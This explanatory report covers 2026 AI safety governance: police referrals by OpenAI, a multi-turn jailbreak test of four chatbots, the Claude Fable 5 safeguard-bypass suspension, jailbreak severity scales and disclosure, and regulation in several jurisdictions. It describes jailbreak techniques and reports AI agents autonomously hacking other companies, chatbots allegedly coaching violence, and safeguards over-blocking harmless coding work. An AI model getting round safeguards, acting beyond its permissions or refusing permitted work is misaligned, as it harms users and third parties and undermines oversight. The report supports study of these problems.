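A lower threshold would give the police more warnings, some of them valuable. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had already dealt with the attacker several times, and she had been in custody under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24. A report from OpenAI would therefore have reached people who had other reasons to worry about her and could have connected it with what they already knew. But it might not have changed anything, since the police's earlier contacts with her did not prevent the attack.

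The main difficulty is that attacks of this kind are extremely rare, while conversations about violence are common. People ask ChatGPT about the news, write crime stories and vent their anger. As with the false alarms described earlier, even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Mistakes are also much more serious than when a classifier wrongly blocks an answer, because a person whom a company wrongly reports could face a search or an arrest.

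A case in Brazil shows how serious those effects can be. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI cited this case as evidence that its reports disrupt violent plots. The report may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. Without the replies, investigators would find it harder to tell whether he was planning a crime, writing fiction or responding to something the chatbot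 had suggested.

A lower reporting threshold also affects users whom the company never reports. To find more possible attackers, staff have to read more private conversations. Some users may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including some it would have encouraged to get help. Others may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody else can see what they write. A determined attacker has more reason to do this than a confused teenager, so a reporting rule probably works best on people who haven't considered that someone might read their chats.

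OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities between July and September 2026, or about two a day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one report per million users. These figures suggest that the threshold for reporting was still high and that the reports were not yet a great burden on the police, especially if they were spread over many countries. But OpenAI did not publish the number for any earlier period, the countries involved, or how many reports led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. The Brazilian case does not seem to be one of these reports, because the man must have been in custody since June.

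On this evidence, it seems reasonable to report to the police the sort of account OpenAI banned in June 2025. Trained staff had already read the conversations, the company thought them serious enough for a ban, and some of the reviewers wanted to call the police. A report adds little to the company's existing intrusion on the user's privacy, although it can still do great harm to someone innocent. The case for sending a classifier's alerts straight to the police is much weaker, because nobody would have checked the context. To judge any threshold between these two, governments would need to know how often reports were right, and only OpenAI and the police could tell them.

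### Canada's bill and a test of four chatbots

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. An earlier online harms bill had lapsed in 2025, and officials had reportedly considered leaving chatbots out of the new one and regulating them later. Instead, the bill would place specific safety duties on companies that provide consumer chatbots. They would have to act responsibly, protect children, assess the risks of their services and publish information about them. An independent Digital Safety Commission would oversee the companies.

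Steel and colleagues at McGill University think the Tumbler Ridge case shows why Parliament should require companies to have safety procedures for certain serious harms instead of letting each company choose its own threshold. In June they published a test of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. The test covered six of the bill's seven categories of harm: inciting violence, violent extremism, stirring up hatred, bullying children, inducing children to harm themselves, and nonconsensual intimate images. They left out the seventh, child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons.

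The researchers had an AI model play a determined user who starts with an innocent question and gradually works towards a harmful request. It pursued ten harmful aims in English and French, up to three times each. A second model, from another company, scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 for how convincing and specific it was. An attempt counted as successful if it scored at least 0.75. Where possible, the team tested both the consumer product and the API, which has fewer added protections.

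Of 420 attempts, 145 succeeded, or 35%. The results varied enormously between companies:

| Chatbot | Success rate through the API | Success rate in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Claude's API complied in 2% of attempts, and its consumer product was also good at refusing. With about 60 attempts on each system, chance could easily explain a difference between 2% and 5%, but not one between 2% and 62%. Meta AI's rate was low because a classifier blocked requests before the model could answer, an approach Steel and colleagues call blunt but effective. ChatGPT's consumer product did better than its API, but the two often ran different models, so the consumer product's added protections may not explain the gap.

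Steel and colleagues conclude that voluntary measures are inconsistent and insufficient. Their results strongly support the first claim. Two companies' chatbots refused nearly everything, so the other companies' failures were technically avoidable. The results show less about how much the weak answers matter, because the test did not compare them with what a person could find elsewhere. The test also measured how well chatbots resisted persistent pressure, but not how often they refused innocent questions, as a strict classifier might.

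The test covers little of what went wrong in early 2026. Grok was not among the four chatbots tested, and for intimate images, the researchers asked only for help finding tools, not for the images themselves. They measured what chatbots wrote, not what companies did about dangerous users, so a company could score perfectly and still miss a banned user's second account.

### The American states' lawsuits

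In October 2026 at least eight US states sued OpenAI. Seven of them, including Arizona, Idaho and West Virginia, filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They sued under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers. The states allege that ChatGPT coached people to hurt or kill others, or to kill themselves. They argue that OpenAI could have foreseen these harms but put profit first and misled the public about how well it had tested its product. The suits also cover AI agents that broke into other companies' systems on their own.

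These allegations were new in the autumn of 2026, and no court had tested them. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident in which an AI agent hacked another AI company. All the events in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, reported that some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended.

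To hold OpenAI responsible for a particular attack, a victim would probably have to show that ChatGPT's help made a difference. The states can avoid that difficult question by using consumer protection law and accusing the company of deceiving its customers, which lets them focus on what OpenAI promised and what it knew. Even if the states win on those grounds, a court may never decide how much ChatGPT contributed to anyone's violence.

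### OpenAI's new limits on information about violence

On 30 October OpenAI announced further changes, to start within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, describes the main ones. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them. It will not piece together how an attack was done, such as which weapons the killer chose or where the weapons came from. It also will not compare in detail the harm different attacks did. Users can still ask about the effects on victims and how to recognise warning signs.

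Teenagers will face stricter limits: ChatGPT will not give them practical information about weapons or security systems, even if a question looks harmless. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and keeps updating the estimate. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

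ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. A pause is a middle option between ignoring a user and banning them, and a paused user may be easier to keep track of than one who has left to open a new account.

The limits on discussing past attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI therefore no longer tries to distinguish historians from people looking for an example to copy, which it could not do reliably. Historians, journalists and people who work to prevent attacks will lose some useful answers. The safety benefit is uncertain because the restricted details include some that are available elsewhere online. The limits may still help if someone drifting towards violence would otherwise spend hours discussing earlier attackers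 with a chatbot that answers every question.

OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and explain how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many reports it makes to the police in each country, how many bans it issues, how many conversations it ends or how often it gets a user's age wrong. The police and the public would learn less from a count of reports alone than from knowing how many of the people OpenAI reported turned out to be dangerous, and how many attackers it had seen but not reported.

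## June to August 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a safeguard bypass

Critics of xAI and OpenAI said the companies had done too little about signs of misuse. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government acted on a warning about Claude Fable 5 in about a day, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The government and Anthropic have given very different accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

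### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Only the safeguards stopped Fable 5's users from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

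That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

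On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required a licence before foreign nationals inside or outside the United States could use either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

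The US government had never used export controls this way. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two breaks with earlier practice. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, was not an export. It had also never used the military intelligence rule, which concerns countries such as China and Russia, to require a licence for every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it 18 days after issuing it, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

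### Two accounts of the jailbreak

On Saturday, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model.

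Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

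On 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got their results with requests that defenders make every day, and needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing patches. She concluded that this was not a bypass. Moussouris knows the field well and gives more detail than anyone in government has. But Anthropic chose her to read the report,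 and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it, so nobody independent could confirm her description.

The published details support Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but they say less about what else the technique could have done. A test on known or planted flaws that weaker models can also find does not show whether the technique would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government does not appear to have published evidence that it did.

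Anthropic and the government also disagree about how they dealt with each other. One source told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic's first position was that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

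Officials may have had other reasons for the order. A few weeks earlier, they had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms company with suspected links to China could use Mythos. Anthropic cut off that company's access. The news site Semafor reported that suspected Chinese access was also part of the reason for the June order, though Anthropic said officials had not raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, but Sacks denied that the company's earlier clashes with the government had played any part. Because officials may have had several motives, the severity of the order is poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

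### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

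On 26 June Lutnick allowed a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline although it had stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could sign up to use it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The evaluators could test the safeguards as well as the models, and Anthropic's staff would work alongside them.

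These promises apply only to Anthropic, but other companies had seen what happened. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

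### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

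Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, although CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. The 99% figure also covers only one technique. Earlier patches were often much less effective against reworded jailbreaks, and Anthropic has not given a figure for altered versions of this technique.

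The fix also made Fable 5 less useful, because the model now blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right that a fix would weaken the model, although Anthropic does seem to have blocked the technique.

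Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Classifiers make many of their mistakes on borderline requests, so a classifier whose threshold sat exactly where requests become dangerous would let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, to block some requests that are probably innocent too, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

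After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk, but with legitimate uses | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
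| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The margin also gives Anthropic some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, and those answers are unlikely to do harm. A narrow but harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, but is still less serious than a universal one. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

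That description fits most of what Amazon found, but the code showing how to exploit a flaw is harder to classify because such code can be used to attack a system or to test a patch. Anthropic lists building exploits as high-risk, while Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a patch works, which is normal defensive work.

### What weaker models could already do

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could repeat the test.

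If the result is right, the new classifier does almost nothing to stop attackers from finding those particular flaws. Attackers it blocks can download Kimi K2.7 instead. They may not even need to leave Anthropic's service, because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws. Programmers with innocent requests still face the extra false alarms. Judged only by the flaws in Amazon's report, the patch probably did more harm than good.

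The best argument for the patch is that the technique might have worked on something more dangerous. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, and a gap in the safeguards that might let it do so deserves attention even if the first people to use the gap found nothing new. The patch also helped end the suspension, which had kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

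Fable 5's safeguards as a whole matter more than this one patch because the underlying model has abilities that weaker models lack. In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI concludes that leading AI is only as safe as its weakest model. That describes misuse that all four models can help with well, but it is too pessimistic about abilities that only one of them has, since jailbreaking Gemini does not give anyone the hacking skills of Mythos.

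### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

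Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
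- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find or that a trusted person has kept secret gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Otherwise the assessors add the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4:

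| Level | Severity |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or for information only |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They may raise it if, for example, Anthropic has no quick way to fix the problem or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

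Because the scores are added, a jailbreak can rate highly without being bad in every respect. One that is hard to use, for example, may still be alarming if it gives experts a powerful new tool. The rule about zero gain prevents a famous and easy jailbreak from getting a high rating if it gives attackers nothing they did not already have.

### A worked example: Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In this hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds the flaw first in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can, and then again today.

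| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above zero, because no other tool finds the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the effort required | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Depends on who knows the technique | Not needed |
| Result | Above CJS-0, with a good case for raising it further | CJS-0 |

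The model does the same thing on both dates. In 2021, it gives the attacker a secret way into a vast number of servers, and the assessors could raise the level because Log4Shell was a new and critical flaw in very common software. Today, it gives the attacker information that a free scanner would also report. Even if the jailbreak now worked on the first try and were widely available online, it would still be at level 0.

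Amazon's jailbreak would probably be at level 0 too if Anthropic is right about the other models. If the government is right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities, the capability gain would be high. The scale doesn't settle which account is correct, but it replaces an argument about the word "serious" with a testable question about what other models can do with the same code.

A jailbreak's rating will fall as other models improve, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, a jailbreak that rates highly in June could drop to level 0 by the following winter. This makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, but it could mislead a government, because the ratings would fall while dangerous help became easier to get. The draft also covers only hacking, not weapons or images.

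### A process for government

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) separately proposed that the government judge each jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these criteria closely match axes on Anthropic's scale.

| What assessors want to know | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
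| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | No direct equivalent |
| How long a task it works for | No direct equivalent | Depth |

Depth means whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a whole conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which CNAS cites, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agents' longer tasks. A single answer may help a hacker with one step of an attack, while a jailbroken agent could do most of the steps. Anthropic's draft leaves out depth unless assessors count it under another axis.

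Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models before rating it. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In June, Anthropic told officials by phone that other models could do the same things, but there was no standing procedure for a neutral team to check that claim before the government acted.

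The response would depend on the rating. A patch might be enough for a minor jailbreak. More serious ones could call for broader changes to the safeguards, limiting access to users with a verified identity or, in the worst case, cutting off the public. The government could also help likely targets improve their security. The June order led straight to a public cutoff, the most drastic of these options. The partial return of Mythos 5 two weeks later was close to limiting access to known users, which might have been a better first step if Anthropic had been able to check who its users were.

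CNAS does not say what rating should trigger each response. Officials would still have to decide how much risk justifies taking a model from millions of people. They could disagree with the developer about that, but both sides would have seen the same test result.

### Reporting a jailbreak to a developer

Amazon could easily get Anthropic's attention, and Amazon's chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. Both find jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, so they have direct experience of this and would benefit if companies treated such work better.

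They have three main complaints. One is that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, either exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws or have no such programme. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

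Their second complaint is about confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if the researcher has been accepted into the programme and has signed an agreement not to discuss the findings. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it gives permission to discuss them. Researchers who sign may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Those who refuse can keep quiet or publish the jailbreak, but publishing it lets criminals use it before anyone has fixed it.

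Third, the developers themselves grade the reports, often by rules they do not publish. A company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it. That would explain why some reports go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence that any developer ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

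Google has given a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its programme. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole type of jailbreak using a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option has a place to explain how the jailbreak works or guarantees a response.

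Google is right that no developer can quickly make a model resist every jailbreak, but that is a weak reason to refuse detailed reports. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in under three weeks. Even if a lasting fix takes years, a developer can use the report to improve a classifier or look for accounts already using the technique.

### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports year-round, publish their grading rules, share jailbreak data with each other, and narrow their confidentiality agreements. Researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected companies about the problem.

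In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house, which would:

1. Accept reports from outside researchers and check who they are.
2. Grade every jailbreak by the same rules, with help from specialists.
3. Tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before anyone publishes it.
4. Pay and credit the researchers, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

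The idea comes from cybersecurity. Since 1988, an American centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs between companies and then published advisories. A similar clearing house would have helped in June by giving Anthropic and the government the same report at the same time, with a grade from someone who worked for neither.

The comparison with software has limits. Once a company repairs an ordinary flaw and users install the update, publishing the details does little harm. But a patched jailbreak may work again after someone rewords it, so even a general description could help attackers. A clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Keeping the exact prompts secret makes published descriptions less useful to attackers, but it doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

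### What companies and governments have adopted

The suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to act, and it moved first. It opened a channel for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. In August, its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks still required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them.

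The company has kept adjusting how much Fable 5 blocks. In August it relaxed the biology classifier, and on 1 September it released Fable 5.1 with further changes to its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. It does some of what a clearing house would do, but developers do not have to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had an agreement for companies to share information, though outsiders do not know how much its members use it.

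In November the Forum proposed its own shared rating system. It grades jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system is close to Anthropic's draft and has wider backing, but it is still a proposal. Neither the independent clearing house nor the standing government process that CNAS wanted appears to exist yet. A shared rating would help the Forum's members and the government talk about the next jailbreak of a closed model, but it would make little difference to someone running an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7.

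## 2023 to December 2026: from orders against one chatbot to duties on developers

The June order against Claude Fable 5 applied to two models from one company, and officials had to rely on an export law to issue it. Regulators had begun similarly three years earlier, when Italy used privacy law to stop ChatGPT. Since then, China, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules for many developers, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. The rules differ most in how much harm must be at stake before they apply and in whether anyone can order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

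### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a data breach had exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision on the case, restates the authority's wider complaints. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Although OpenAI meant it for users over 13, it had no age check, so children could get answers unsuited to their age.

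OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

By then OpenAI had rewritten its privacy notice and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Returning Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give a date of birth. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false information about them. OpenAI said it could not technically correct such errors, which is consistent with how a model learns, since the model's weights contain no separate entry for each person that a programmer could edit.

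OpenAI made changes within weeks of the order because it wanted its Italian users back. But most of the changes were to notices and forms around the model, and a child could still type a false date of birth. In its final decision of November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI contested in court. These measures did not apply to other chatbots, so in January 2025 the Garante had to issue a new order against DeepSeek. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's published weights.

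### China's duty to correct the model

China's central government regulated a whole class of services rather than a single chatbot. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

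A Chinese provider that finds its service producing unlawful content must promptly stop the output, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the case. OpenAI and Anthropic do many of these things voluntarily, but Chinese providers have less freedom to decide which cases to report.

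An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat the unlawful output. The final version has no such deadline, which is probably wise, since a model retrained on time can still give the same answer to a reworded request.

The breadth of the term "unlawful" limits what other countries can learn from these rules, because it covers calls to overthrow the socialist system as well as incitement to violence and obscene material. A Chinese chatbot that refuses more requests may therefore be more heavily censored without being any harder to misuse for fraud.

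Chinese standards limit how often a service may refuse acceptable questions, which is rare elsewhere. Requirements that a national standards committee issued in 2024 call for a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, so a provider can't pass by blocking everything. China later turned the requirements into a more detailed national standard. In its introduction to the translated *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Georgetown research centre CSET doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

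Chinese regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and can have foreign services blocked. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so the duties to stop, correct and report do not apply when someone in another country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union had nearly finished drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers then "scrambled to modify" it to cover such models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's duties for developers have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

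The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the European Commission can add a model that used less computing but is just as capable. A developer of such a model has to:

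- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. In July 2025 independent experts working with the Commission finished a code of practice with the details. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

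That chapter requires a developer to always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model and sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

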